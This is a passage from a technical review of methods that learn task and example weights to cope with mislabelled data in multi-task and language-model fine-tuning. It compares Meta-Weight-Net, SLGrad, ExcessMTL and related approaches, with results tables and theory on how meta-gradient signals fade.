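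Shu and colleagues learn the rule from clean validation data. Their weighting function, $V(L;\Theta)$, is a small network with one hidden layer of 100 units. It takes an example's loss as input and produces a weight between 0 and 1. Training alternates between three steps: a virtual step on the weighted training batch, an update of $\Theta$ to lower the validation loss at the virtual parameters, and a real step with the updated function. The middle step is

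$$\Theta \leftarrow \Theta + \frac{\eta\,\eta_w}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j\, \frac{\partial V(L_j;\Theta)}{\partial \Theta}$$

where $n$ is the batch size and $a_j$ is the alignment score of example $j$, with the validation gradient taken after the virtual step. If examples with a high loss mostly have negative scores, the function learns to give less weight to high losses in general. It has only about 300 parameters, and every batch contributes evidence to all of them.

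The learned curves matched the older rules. With 40% uniform noise, the weight fell steadily as the loss rose, and when some classes were rare, it rose with the loss. On Clothing1M, a set of a million online shop pictures labelled from the surrounding text, the weight first rose with the loss and then fell. Moderately difficult examples therefore got the most weight, and those with the highest losses, which are more likely to be mislabelled, got less.

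The next table gives test accuracies in percent from Shu and colleagues, who used 1,000 clean images for validation. In the last two rows, each mislabeled image was assigned to one of two classes.

| Noise | Dataset | Plain training | Plain, then fine-tuning | Learning to reweight | Meta-Weight-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | CIFAR-10 | 95.60 | 95.65 | 92.38 | 94.52 |
| None | CIFAR-100 | 79.95 | 80.88 | 72.99 | 78.76 |
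| Uniform, 40% | CIFAR-10 | 68.07 | 80.47 | 86.92 | 89.27 |
| Uniform, 40% | CIFAR-100 | 51.11 | 52.49 | 60.79 | 67.73 |
| Uniform, 60% | CIFAR-10 | 53.12 | 78.75 | 82.24 | 84.07 |
| Uniform, 60% | CIFAR-100 | 30.92 | 38.16 | 48.15 | 58.75 |
| Two wrong classes, 40% | CIFAR-10 | 70.77 | 74.07 | 85.66 | 87.54 |
| Two wrong classes, 40% | CIFAR-100 | 43.01 | 46.37 | 50.98 | 58.64 |

Meta-Weight-Net beat learning to reweight in every row. Shu and colleagues attribute this to its weights settling during training, while those of learning to reweight kept fluctuating. With no noise, learning to reweight scored 3 and 7 points below plain training and Meta-Weight-Net about 1 point below, so weighting examples can lower accuracy when the labels are already good. When 40% of labels were flipped into two classes, both methods were beaten by one that estimates how often each class is mislabeled as another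 and corrects the loss accordingly (88.92% and 62.22%).

This comparison did not include random weights, and its plain baseline was again weak. In Chen, Zheng and colleagues' rerun with 40% uniform noise, Meta-Weight-Net improved on plain training by 2.1 and 1.1 points, compared with 21 and 17 points in the original.

The same researchers also fine-tuned a pre-trained network on Clothing1M, a setup closer to typical multi-task fine-tuning. Plain training reached 65.02%, fine-tuning on the clean images afterwards 67.68%, Meta-Weight-Net 68.46% and learning to reweight 68.80%. Chen, Zheng and colleagues suggest that a pre-trained network is stable enough to benefit from fast-changing weights. But the two weighting methods differ by only 0.34 points, too little to support that explanation.

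A weighting function that takes only the loss as input cannot distinguish a rare but correct example from a mislabelled one with the same loss. In multi-task training, the function must also account for differences between tasks, because a loss of 2 may be ordinary for word prediction and extreme for a yes-or-no question. Hwang and colleagues' weighting network dealt with this by taking the task and the label as inputs along with the loss.

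Even one weight per example can be too coarse. If a picture of a cat has the label "dog", its gradient wrongly pushes the model toward "dog" and away from "cat", but correctly pushes it away from "bird". Chen, Zheng and colleagues gave each of these components its own weight and reached 88.14% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform label noise, compared with 86.46% for Meta-Weight-Net. Their technique applies only to classification with one label per example.

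Later work tries to avoid using clean validation labels. *LiLAW* (Moturu, Muzammil and colleagues, 2025) replaces the weighting network with three learned numbers that control the weights of easy, moderate and hard examples. The researchers report higher accuracy across many image datasets, especially with heavy noise. However, their update holds the model fixed and lowers the weighted validation loss directly, so it never measures whether a training step helped. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) applies example reweighting to language models trained on unreliable human preferences between pairs of answers.

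### SLGrad: example weights within auxiliary tasks

Grégoire and colleagues extended example weights to several tasks in an algorithm called SLGrad. If $a_{ij}$ is the alignment score of example $j$ from task $i$ with the end-task validation gradient, its weight is

$$w_{ij} = \frac{\max(a_{ij}, 0)}{\sum_{k}\sum_{l} \max(a_{kl}, 0)}$$

The sum runs over all examples of all tasks in the batch, so tasks have no separate weights. A task's share of the update is the total weight of its examples. In the opening example, the mislabelled 20% would get no weight, and training would still use the rest of the dataset.

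SLGrad computes the scores directly from the current gradients, without taking the virtual step. It needs one more forward pass and two more backward passes than training with fixed weights, plus a separate gradient for every example. On CIFAR-10, computing the virtual step explicitly improved results only slightly.

In a small regression experiment with 1,000 examples, Grégoire and colleagues trained on an end task and one related auxiliary task, adding random errors to the training targets at levels of 40% and 70%. SLGrad's mean squared errors were 0.03 and 0.04, compared with 0.86 and 1.07 for uniform weights. SLGrad gave noisy examples zero weight early in training and later concentrated weight on the harder clean examples.

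They also turned CIFAR-10 into ten yes-or-no tasks, one per class, with recognising airplanes as the end task. The table gives the end-task test loss, so lower is better. The random weights here apply to tasks rather than to examples. "Best alternative" means the lowest loss among the seven other methods.

| Labels | Uniform weights | Random task weights | OL-AUX | Best alternative | SLGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
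| Correct | 0.336 | 0.251 | 0.237 | 0.235 | 0.249 |
| 40% uniform flips | 0.586 | 0.572 | 0.591 | 0.557 | 0.288 |
| 70% uniform flips | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 20% flips to background | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.28 |

SLGrad had a large advantage when labels were flipped uniformly and almost none otherwise. But example weights can also help without label noise. In another experiment with correct labels, where the end task was to read one of two overlapping digits, SLGrad's loss was 0.77, compared with 1.16 for the best alternative.

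SLGrad's large advantage under uniform flips is less impressive than it looks. One in ten CIFAR-10 images shows an airplane, so a model that gives every image a 10% probability of showing one has a loss of 0.325. SLGrad beat this constant guess at 40% noise but not at 70%. At 40% noise, the other methods had losses between 0.557 and 0.591, close to the 0.577 from always guessing 42%. If each yes-or-no label flipped with a probability of 40%, then 42% of the training images would be labeled "airplane". The other networks may have learned little more than this inflated frequency, which a few clean labels could correct.

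SLGrad also had a clean validation set equal to 20% of the training data. Grégoire and colleagues did not fine-tune any of the other networks on this set or compare SLGrad with learning to reweight.

As the noise increased from 0% to 40%, the weight on the end task fell and the weights on seven of the nine auxiliary tasks rose. Grégoire and colleagues interpret this to mean that the auxiliary tasks supplied useful features that the end task's labels no longer provided.

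### Task weights and example weights compared

Chen, Wang and colleagues ran the most useful experiment for choosing between the two kinds of weight. Their end task was to identify 200 species of bird, and the auxiliary tasks were to recognise 312 visual attributes, such as head colour, in the same pictures. They built each weight from three factors:

$$w_{ij} = \sigma(\alpha_i)\;\sigma(P_i^\top c_{ij})\;\sigma(b_i \hat{L}_{ij} + d_i)$$

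The function $\sigma$ keeps each factor non-negative. The first factor is a task weight. The second measures how well the example's features, $c_{ij}$, match $P_i$, a learned prototype for the task. The third depends on the example's normalised loss, $\hat{L}_{ij}$, and can learn to filter out wrong labels. A set of 200 clean end-task examples guided the learning.

Removing factors or tasks shows what each contributes. The table gives accuracies in percent. The label errors are uniform and affect only the end task. In the last column, only 20% of the training examples have an end-task label.

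| Method | Correct labels | 20% wrong | 40% wrong | 60% wrong | Few labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End task only, no weights | 73.86 | 65.89 | 54.94 | 36.91 | 38.35 |
| All tasks, task weights only | 72.90 | 65.93 | 54.82 | 40.95 | 39.97 |
| End task only, example weights | 75.47 | 70.18 | 61.84 | 39.65 | 38.44 |
| All tasks, both kinds of weight | 77.04 | 72.77 | 65.98 | 50.70 | 51.21 |

With 20% or 40% of the end-task labels wrong, example weights gave most of the improvement and task weights alone gave none. At 60%, neither type of weight added more than about 4 points by itself, but together they added almost 14. The end task then had too few correct labels to learn from, so the network needed the auxiliary tasks as well as a way to filter out the wrong labels.

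Learning 313 task weights from 200 examples was not worthwhile here. When only a fifth of the training examples had end-task labels, tuning a single weight shared by all the auxiliary tasks reached 48.15%, while learning a separate weight for each task reached only 39.97%.

Learning a separate free weight for every example in every task did even worse, scoring 71.38% with correct labels, below training on the end task alone. Chen, Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since there are millions of weights. But their own formula also has many more parameters than the 200 guiding examples, so the number of parameters alone doesn't explain the difference. It probably matters more that all examples of a task share the same parameters in their formula. Free weights can still help find errors. *Instance-Level Task Parameters* (Vasu, Saxena and Tuzel, 2021) also learned a parameter for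 every example and task, and used these parameters to detect corrupted labels reliably.

### Choosing what to weight

The location of the errors matters most, and checking 50 random examples from each dataset by hand can usually reveal it. That is enough to distinguish a dataset with 20% wrong labels from one whose labels are almost all right or almost all wrong.

**Task weights work well when whole tasks are good or bad.** *Auxiliary Learning by Implicit Differentiation* (2020) gave each auxiliary task in a regression problem a different amount of label noise, and the learned task weights followed the noise levels. Averaging over examples also makes task scores more reliable than single-example scores. Suppose mislabelled examples have scores with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 2. About 31% of them would have a positive score and keep some weight, but the average over 100 of them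 would almost never be positive.

Weighting individual examples is useful when the errors are scattered through one dataset. Learning to Reweight suits a short fine-tuning run because it has nothing to learn in advance. Meta-Weight-Net is more stable in longer runs, provided that a high loss indicates a wrong label. Random example weights need no clean data and almost no extra computation, so they belong in any comparison of these methods.

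Combining task weights with example weights is a good choice if several datasets contain scattered errors. With two or three auxiliary tasks, SLGrad's rule is the simplest option. With dozens of tasks, multiplying a task weight by a shared function of the example's loss is safer than learning a free weight for each example. Similar tasks can share one task weight if the validation set is small.

Task weights are the better starting point when the labels are mostly right. Example weights are then less certain to help and can lower accuracy, as they did in Shu and colleagues' experiments without noise.

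The size of the validation set limits all of these choices. With fewer than about a hundred validation examples in a varied language task, learning only a handful of task weights is the more cautious option. With a thousand or more, plain fine-tuning may be competitive.

Task weights also suit large models better because they take less compute than example weights. *DataFlex* (2026) points out that learning to reweight and Meta-Weight-Net were designed for classification at moderate scale, and that computing a signal for every example takes more compute as the model and the dataset grow. Where a manual check or a simple rule can identify the wrong labels, removing those examples before training takes less compute and has the same effect as giving them a weight of zero.

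## What the meta-gradient does with mislabelled tasks

Checking labels by hand catches gross errors, but some auxiliary datasets will still contain wrong labels when training starts. Whether the meta-gradient lowers the weight of these datasets depends on the share of wrong labels and on how much the model has already learned. Both effects appear even in a model with a single parameter.

### One parameter and a share of flipped labels

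Suppose the true label is always 1. The model has one adjustable number, $z$, and gives the true label the probability $s = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The derivative of the usual logarithmic loss with respect to $z$ is $s-1$ if the label is 1 and $s$ if it is 0. The trusted validation set has only correct labels, so its gradient is $s-1$. An auxiliary task with a share $p$ of its labels flipped has the average gradient

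$$(1-p)(s-1) + p\,s = s-(1-p)$$

and therefore the alignment score

$$a = (s-1)\bigl(s-(1-p)\bigr)$$

| Model's probability $s$ | No flips | 40% flipped | 50% flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0 | −0.04 | −0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.0001 | −0.0039 | −0.0049 | −0.0099 |

Training on the auxiliary task alone would take $s$ to $1-p$, the share of its labels that are correct. While $s$ is below $1-p$, the auxiliary task and the end task push the model in the same direction. A task with 40% of its labels flipped therefore helps until the model is 60% confident and does harm afterwards. The meta-gradient cannot detect random labels at the start, because a model that gives each label a probability of 0.5 already fits them as well as possible. Their score turns negative only once the model has learned from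 other data.

Every score shrinks toward zero as $s$ approaches 1, because the validation gradient does. A clean task's score shrinks with the square of $1-s$, while a fully flipped task's score shrinks roughly in proportion to $1-s$. Late in training, the meta-gradient therefore still lowers the weights of mislabelled tasks after it has almost stopped raising the weights of clean ones.

The evidence against a lightly mislabelled task is never strong. The lowest score a task can reach is $-p^2/4$, at $s = 1-p/2$. With 10% of labels flipped ($p = 0.1$), that is −0.0025, compared with +0.20 at the start of training. Even at this lowest point, about one in six training batches of 32 examples would contain few enough flipped labels to have a positive score.

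Rules that add up scores over a run react even later. If the model trains only on the end task, in small steps, an auxiliary task's accumulated score times the learning rate equals the fall in that auxiliary task's loss. With 40% flips, this loss falls from 0.693 to a minimum of 0.673 at $s = 0.6$ and returns to 0.693 when $s$ is about 0.69. The task's weight would therefore stay above its starting value until the model was about 69% confident, even though the task became harmful at 60%.

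This all assumes that both tasks use the same output. Separate heads can reverse the conclusion about a task whose labels are all flipped. Let the shared body produce $z$, and let the auxiliary head multiply it by −1, as it would after learning the inverted labels. The auxiliary task's gradient with respect to $z$ is then $s-1$, and its score is $(s-1)^2$, the same as a clean task's. This makes sense because a dataset with "yes" and "no" swapped throughout still trains the body to tell the two cases apart. A language model that answers every task in text has no separate head to learn the inversion, so the same dataset would do harm unless its prompts differed enough for the model to treat it as a separate task.

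### Alignment, filtering and loss of filtering

Fading scores are also central to the theory in *Revisiting Meta-Learning with Noisy Labels*. Zhang and colleagues track the weights of individual training examples throughout training. The labels are +1 and −1, the loss is half the squared error, and the network initially outputs zero for every input. Each weight starts at one half and is updated by the one-step meta-gradient, and the algorithm clips it to between 0 and 1.

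The proof relies on two strong assumptions. The network is extremely wide, so the similarity $K$ of two inputs, defined as the inner product of the gradients of their outputs, barely changes during training. And $K$ is above some positive number $\gamma$ for any two inputs of the same class and below $-\gamma$ for inputs of different classes. To first order, the weight of example $i$ then changes at each step by

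$$\Delta w_i \approx \eta\,\eta_w\, u_i \sum_j K_{ij}\, u_j^{\text{val}}$$

where $u$ is the output minus the label and the sum runs over the validation examples.

This is the same product of input similarity and error agreement as in the cat and dog picture example. At the start, $u$ is the label with its sign reversed, so the direction each weight moves depends only on the labels and the similarities.

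Training then goes through three phases:

1. **Alignment.** Correctly labelled examples gain weight and mislabelled ones lose it, until all the weights have reached 1 or 0. This takes $1 + 1/(m\,\eta\,\eta_w\,\gamma)$ steps with $m$ validation examples. If $m = 100$, $\eta\eta_w = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, it takes 11 steps.
2. **Filtering.** The network now learns only from correct labels. Its outputs move away from the wrong labels, so $u_i$ grows for the mislabelled examples and keeps pushing their weights down. The weights stay at 0 while the validation error shrinks.
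3. **Loss of filtering.** The validation errors $u^{\text{val}}$ eventually become so small that the approximation errors outweigh the signal. These errors are of order $\eta + d^{-1/4}$, where $d$ is the width of the network. From then on, nothing guarantees that mislabelled examples keep a weight of zero.

The third phase is the same fading as in the one-parameter model. The theorem's guarantee no longer holds in this phase, but the theorem doesn't prove that mislabelled examples regain weight. In an experiment with two classes of handwritten digits, their weights did drift slowly up from zero, so it matters when the weight updates stop.

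The assumption about similarities is stricter than it needs to be. Zhang and colleagues show that the proof still works if all similarities share a constant offset, provided the validation errors of the two classes nearly cancel. Their measurements on the digits supported this weaker assumption, but it still requires every training input to resemble the validation examples of its own class more than those of the other class, which is doubtful for an auxiliary task with a different kind of input.

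The theorem also concerns single examples, and averaging over a task changes the result. If the output for inputs of class +1 is $f$, a task with a share $p$ of flipped labels has an average error of $f-(1-2p)$ on those inputs. With 40% of labels flipped, the task's score stays positive until $f$ reaches 0.2, which corresponds to $s = 0.6$ in the one-parameter model. The task's weight would therefore rise at first, even though example weights would distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones from the first step. For tasks whose labels are all correct or all incorrect, the three phases should also apply to task weights, under the same assumptions.

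### A signal that does not fade

Zhang and colleagues used the analysis to design a cheaper method, feature-based reweighting. It replaces gradient similarity with the similarity of features, the numbers that the network passes to its output layer. For each training batch:

1. Subtract the average feature vector of the clean examples from all feature vectors, then take the inner product of each training example with each clean example.
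2. For each training example, subtract its average similarity to the second most similar class, so that on average only the most similar class keeps a positive value.
3. Keep the sign of a value if the two labels agree. If they disagree, reverse the sign and divide by the number of classes minus one.
4. Add up the values and move the example's weight in that direction, clipping it to between 0 and 1.

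The published update subtracts the sum instead of adding it. This is apparently a misprint, since subtracting would lower the weights of correctly labelled examples. The method needs no virtual training step. Its signal depends on whether the labels agree rather than on the size of the validation error, so it doesn't vanish once the network has fitted the clean examples.

The next table compares its test accuracy, in percent, with that of Meta-Weight-Net, using 2,000 clean images for both benchmarks. In the rows with one wrong class, each mislabelled image got the label of a particular related class.

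| Noise | Dataset | Plain training | Meta-Weight-Net, last epoch | Meta-Weight-Net, best epoch | Feature-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20% | CIFAR-10 | 87.0 | 85.8 | 91.2 | 92.3 |
| Uniform, 50% | CIFAR-10 | 78.2 | 74.5 | 85.6 | 87.0 |
| One wrong class, 40% | CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 77.8 | 88.6 | 90.6 |
| Uniform, 20% | CIFAR-100 | 58.7 | 63.0 | 67.5 | 73.4 |
| Uniform, 50% | CIFAR-100 | 42.5 | 46.5 | 58.2 | 65.4 |
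| One wrong class, 40% | CIFAR-100 | 42.7 | 45.3 | 53.4 | 73.2 |

Meta-Weight-Net lost between 4.5 and 11.7 points from its best epoch to its last, and on CIFAR-10 it ended below plain training every time. Losing its ability to filter out mislabelled data could produce this drop, but so could other kinds of overfitting, and Zhang and colleagues don't report how its weights changed in these runs.

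Feature-based reweighting beat FINE, the strongest earlier method in most of the comparisons, by 1 to 3 points in four of the six settings and by 11.5 points on CIFAR-100 with one wrong class. It lost by 0.3 points in the remaining setting. On Clothing1M, a dataset of online shop pictures with real labelling errors, it reached 74.16%, compared with 73.27% for the best alternative and 68.94% for plain training. Features take less compute than gradient similarities, and switching between the two changed the CIFAR results by less than one point. None of the comparisons includes plain fine-tuning on the 2,000 clean images, which was a strong baseline in earlier experiments.

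The method would need changes before it could weight auxiliary tasks. It compares class labels directly, but summarization and translation have no classes in common.

### Do weights matter in a model that can fit everything?

A more basic objection is that weights may affect how training proceeds but not the final model. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* for some over-parameterised models, which have more parameters than training examples and can fit every label. ERM, or empirical risk minimisation, is ordinary unweighted training.

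The argument is simplest for a linear model with squared loss. Each gradient step adds some multiple of each training input to the parameters, and the loss weights affect only the multiples. If the inputs are linearly independent, only one set of parameters reachable this way fits all the labels exactly. Training therefore ends at the same parameters under any weighting that brings the training error to zero, even if the weights change during training.

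Suppose two training inputs have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Each step multiplies the error on an example by $1-\eta w$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $w$ is the example's weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the error halves in about 7 steps for an example with weight 1 and in about 693 steps for one with weight 0.01, but both errors eventually go to zero. A low weight on a mislabelled auxiliary task would therefore delay memorising the wrong labels but not prevent it.

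Zhai and colleagues checked the linear result on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one, using a model with 784 parameters. Unweighted training, fixed weights that balanced the two digits, and weights that adapted to the worse-fitted digit all converged to the same parameters. They also extended the proof in several directions:

- For very wide networks with squared loss, the predictions of weighted and unweighted training become the same as the width grows.
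- For linear classifiers with logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction ends up the same as in unweighted training. That direction gives the largest possible margin between the classes.
- A penalty on moving far from the initial parameters makes a difference only if it is strong enough to stop the model from fitting the training data. In a wide network with squared loss, if the training error falls below $\epsilon$, the predictions differ from those of unweighted training by at most the order of $\sqrt{\epsilon}$.

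The objection requires linearly independent inputs, so it doesn't cover two tasks that give different labels to the same input through the same output. A model can't fit both labels, so the weights determine the compromise. With squared loss, a label of +1 at weight 1 and a label of −1 at weight 0.25 give a prediction of 0.6, however long training lasts. The proofs also assume no early stopping. Zhai and colleagues focused on correctly labelled data in which some groups are rare, rather than on label noise.

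Zhang and colleagues reply that the objection relies on weights converging to positive limits and leaves out the influence of a trusted set. In their analysis, the trusted set drives the weights of mislabelled examples to exactly zero. An example with zero weight contributes nothing to any training step, so the model never has to fit its label.

The reply works for clipped weights in the filtering phase. It is weaker for a softmax, which never gives a weight of exactly zero. In the linear example, the error remaining after many small steps is about $e^{-\eta \sum_t w_t}$, so it depends on the sum of the task's weights over the whole run. If a softmax weight starts at one third and halves every 10 steps, the sum levels off at about 5. With a learning rate of 0.1, the model then fits about 40% of the wrong label and stops. If the weight levels off at 0.01 instead, the sum keeps growing and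 the model eventually fits the wrong label completely. Shrinking the raw weights towards equality protects helpful tasks, but it also creates this kind of floor for harmful ones.

In the third phase, once the validation error is small, mislabelled examples can regain positive weights, so in a long enough run the objection applies again despite the reply. Neither proof is much use for predicting a short fine-tuning run, which ends well before these limits. In such a run, a weight of 0.01 may have practically the same effect as a weight of zero, because each halving takes 693 steps, which is longer than many runs.

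Zhai and colleagues conclude in favour of fine-tuning in general. If the final model depends on the data and the starting point but not on the weights, a better starting point is one of the few things that can improve it, and pre-training provides one.

*Select-then-differentiate* handles over-parameterisation differently. Many parameter settings can fit the training data about equally well and still differ on validation data, so its algorithm, HG-MS, trains several short branches, keeps the one with the lowest validation loss, and computes the derivative for the loss weights there. The trusted set then influences the choice among equally good fits as well as the loss weights, which makes overfitting to that set more likely.

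### ExcessMTL and noise in whole tasks

In *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested whether wrong labels in one task damage the others. They corrupted whole tasks, whereas most label-noise experiments corrupt examples within one dataset. All the tasks matter in their setting, so there is no single end task.

Many weighting methods in this setting give more weight to tasks with a high loss, on the assumption that these need more training, but this assumption fails when labels are wrong. In the one-parameter model at $s = 0.6$, the loss is 0.51 on a clean task and 0.67 on a task with 40% of its labels flipped. These methods would give the flipped task more weight, even though its loss is already at its minimum and the clean task's loss can still fall to zero.

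ExcessMTL, the method of He and colleagues, therefore weights each task by its excess risk, the difference between its current loss and the lowest loss that any model could achieve. In the example, the excess risks are 0.51 for the clean task and 0 for the flipped one. The lowest achievable loss is unknown in practice, so ExcessMTL estimates the excess risk from the task's gradients:

$$\hat{E}_i = \sum_k \frac{g_{i,k}^2}{\sqrt{\sum_{\tau \le t} g_{i,k,\tau}^2}}$$

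Here $g_{i,k}$ is the task's current gradient for shared parameter $k$, and the sum under the root covers all steps so far. The root is a proxy for the curvature of the loss. A large gradient where the curvature is low suggests that the loss is still far above its minimum. The algorithm then sets the task weights with the same softmax rule as META-TARTAN, using $\hat{E}_i$ in place of the cosine. To make different kinds of loss comparable, it divides each estimate by its average over the first three epochs.

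He and colleagues varied the share of corrupted training examples in the noisy tasks from 0 to 100% and kept the test data clean. In classification, a corrupted label was a random draw from all the classes. In regression, they added random noise with the same variance as the target. They used four collections:

| Data | Tasks | Noisy part |
|---|---|---|
| MultiMNIST | Read two digits in one picture | Lower right digit |
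| Office-Home | Recognise 65 kinds of object in four styles of image | Product images |
| NYUv2 | Label pixels, depth and surface angles in rooms | Pixel labels |
| SARCOS | Predict the forces at seven joints of a robot arm | First two joints |

ExcessMTL's performance on the clean tasks hardly changed as the noise increased. The other four adaptive methods tended to move weight towards the noisy task, and their performance on the clean tasks fell. In extreme cases on MultiMNIST, the clean digit's weight dropped to zero. When the product labels in Office-Home were completely random, all the other adaptive methods failed on the clean image styles.

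Uniform weighting did surprisingly well on MultiMNIST, where it was only slightly worse than ExcessMTL, and it also did well on SARCOS. An adaptive method with the wrong criterion can therefore be worse than uniform weighting. But on Office-Home with noise, uniform weighting did worse than most of the adaptive methods, and on the room images it undertrained the surface-angle task even without noise, because that task's loss is numerically small.

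Clean validation data seems to help only a little when labels are noisy. He et al. set aside 20% of the Office-Home training data as a clean validation set for MOML, which chooses task weights on validation data. At high noise levels, MOML did slightly better than a similar method that used the training data, but its performance still dropped sharply. They conclude that a clean validation set does not solve the problem of label noise.

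That conclusion is too broad for the end-task setting. MOML optimises for all four image styles, including the one with corrupted training labels, and its rule for combining them tends to favour tasks with small gradients. An end-task meta-gradient measures only whether a step on the corrupted labels lowers the end-task loss. He et al. did not test such a method.

ExcessMTL cannot replace it either. Excess risk measures how much the model still has to learn about a task, so a correctly labelled but irrelevant task would get a high weight while the model was bad at it. The estimate also becomes misleading if the network can memorise random labels, because the loss on those labels then keeps falling. He et al. therefore added weight decay in the experiments with over-parameterised networks.

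There is little direct evidence on how meta-gradients treat noisy tasks, and it is inconsistent. In experiments described earlier, *Auxiliary Learning by Implicit Differentiation* learned weights that followed the noise levels, Auto-λ left a task of pure noise near its starting weight, and OL-AUX kept raising the weight of a task with random labels. The one-parameter model fits the first two results but not the third, because it gives random labels a score of zero at first and a negative score later.

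### Corrupted sources in language-model fine-tuning

Few studies have tested learned weights on language-model mixtures with corrupted tasks, and most of those tests are easy. In *ScaleBiO*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on two sources from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with model answers. One source had 1,000 intact examples, and the other had 9,000 examples with a single full stop in place of each answer. With 1,000 intact examples as validation data, the learned weight of the corrupted source fell to almost zero, even though it made up 90% of the training data.

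This corresponds to the column with all labels flipped, where the score is strongly negative from the start. The intact source also came from the same collection as the validation data, so the method only had to find the source that matched. *Select-then-differentiate* adapts the test for GPT-2 and reports a lower final test loss for HG-MS than for any other method it compared. *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization* (2026) uses a newer model, Llama-3.2-1B, and a subtler contrast. It groups training answers by quality and validates only on the preferred ones, so a good method should shift weight to the preferred group. That group again matches the validation set by design.

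Work on noisy language data more often weights individual examples. *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning* (2025) weights each question by its effect on a small trusted set. It also warns against just adding the trusted set's loss to the training loss, because harmful examples in the noisy data can still erode the model's existing abilities. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) likewise says that reweighting reduces the influence of noisy or poisoned samples, and it discusses weighting whole domains mainly in terms of efficiency and effectiveness.

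A harder test would use several auxiliary tasks in which 10% to 40% of the answers are plausible but wrong. The one-parameter model predicts that the weight of such a task first rises and later falls. Experiments without task weights suggest that such data do affect training differently early and late. In *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning on 800 mathematics problems, rewarding answers that matched the label. With half of the labels wrong, accuracy at first rose about equally fast on correctly and incorrectly labelled problems, but later fell behind on the incorrectly labelled ones.

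Their explanation is that steps on correctly labelled problems also improve the model's answers to the others. In their theory, correct answers keep gaining as long as the noise rate is below

$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}$$

where $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average strengths of the updates from correct and wrong labels, and $\gamma$ measures how well learning carries over between problems. If $\gamma = 1$ and the strengths are equal, the limit is 50%, the same as in the one-parameter model at $s = 0.5$. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, it falls to 33%.

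Yang and colleagues also distinguish wrong answers that the model sometimes produces from those it never produces. The first kind earns rewards, so the model learns the mistake. The second kind never earns a reward, so all attempts at the problem score the same and the model learns nothing from it, but this still does damage. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 24.8% before training, 44.5% after training with 10% of such labels, 38.7% with 30% and 36.1% with 50%. When they replaced suspicious labels with the model's own consistent majority answers, accuracy stayed between 44.4% and 44.9% at all three noise levels.

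A meta-gradient based on inner products would also fail to detect labels of the second kind. These labels produce no gradient, so their alignment score is zero and the meta-gradient does not lower the task's weight, while the task continues to use training time.

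## When one-step weights are short-sighted

Helpful, correctly labelled tasks can lose their weight too. On the first pass through the data, the end task's training gradient and the validation gradient have the same expected value, because their examples come from the same source. No other gradient of the same length can have a larger inner product with the validation gradient. Training on the end task alone is therefore usually the fastest way to lower the end-task loss in a single step, so any rule whose weights sum to one gradually shifts weight to the end task. The helpful task in the earlier softmax example lost most of its weight this way.

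The benefit of less overfitting doesn't appear within a single step. A small end task soon runs out of new examples, and its training gradient then gradually diverges from the validation gradient. Auxiliary data would help most from that point on, but by then the end task has a much larger weight. In the softmax example, its raw weight is ahead by 3 after 100 steps, so the scores would have to favour the auxiliary task by the same margin for another 100 steps to cancel the difference.

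### A separate head for the validation gradient

Dery and colleagues observed this collapse with citation classification as the end task and masked-word prediction on other computer-science papers as the auxiliary task. When they computed the validation gradient through the end task's ordinary head, the end task's weight rose towards 1 and the auxiliary task's weight fell towards 0. With a separate validation head, the auxiliary task gained weight early in training, but the end task's weight did not fall to zero, and both weights later levelled off. F1 was 1.7 points higher with the separate head.

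The curves are better evidence than the score, because the three runs in the main results for this pair of tasks had a standard deviation much larger than 1.7 points. If the gain is measured from the average of those runs, the collapsed version did about as well as uniform weights.

The remedy adds a short inner loop to every weight update:

1. Freeze the shared body and train the validation head for ten steps on 16 or 32 end-task training examples, with weight decay to limit overfitting.
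2. Compute the validation loss through this head and take its gradient for the body.
3. Score every task, including the end task, against this gradient.

A single-matrix head $\Phi$ shows why this helps. An error signal $e$ at the output sends the gradient $\Phi^\top e$ to the body. When a training example and a validation example have the same error and use the same head, the inner product of their gradients is $\lVert \Phi^\top e \rVert^2$, which is never negative. With a separately trained head $\Phi^*$, the product becomes $e^\top \Phi\, \Phi^{*\top} e$, which can have either sign because two heads can recognise the same classes from different features. Sharing a head therefore gives the end task an advantage over the auxiliary tasks, which don't share the validation head, and using a separate head reduces this advantage.

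It also makes the score measure how useful the body would be to a newly trained classifier, rather than the next step's effect on the current one. But with six classes, ten steps on 16 examples train only a crude head. Some of the improvement may come from a noisier validation gradient, which lowers the end task's cosine along with all the others and so slows the collapse.

### Implicit differentiation

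The exact alternative judges a weight by where training ends. Once training with weights $w$ has converged, the weighted gradients cancel:

$$\sum_k w_k \nabla L_k(\theta^*(w)) = 0$$

Raising $w_i$ slightly adds a little of $\nabla L_i$ to the sum, and the parameters have to shift until it is zero again. Differentiating the equation by $w_i$ gives

$$\nabla L_i(\theta^*) + H\,\frac{\partial \theta^*}{\partial w_i} = 0$$

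where $H$ is the Hessian of the weighted training loss at $\theta^*$. The inverse Hessian, $H^{-1}$, is the matrix that undoes multiplication by $H$. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, it multiplies by $1/\lambda$. Solving for the shift and applying the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{val}}(\theta^*(w))}{\partial w_i} = -\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla L_i(\theta^*)$$

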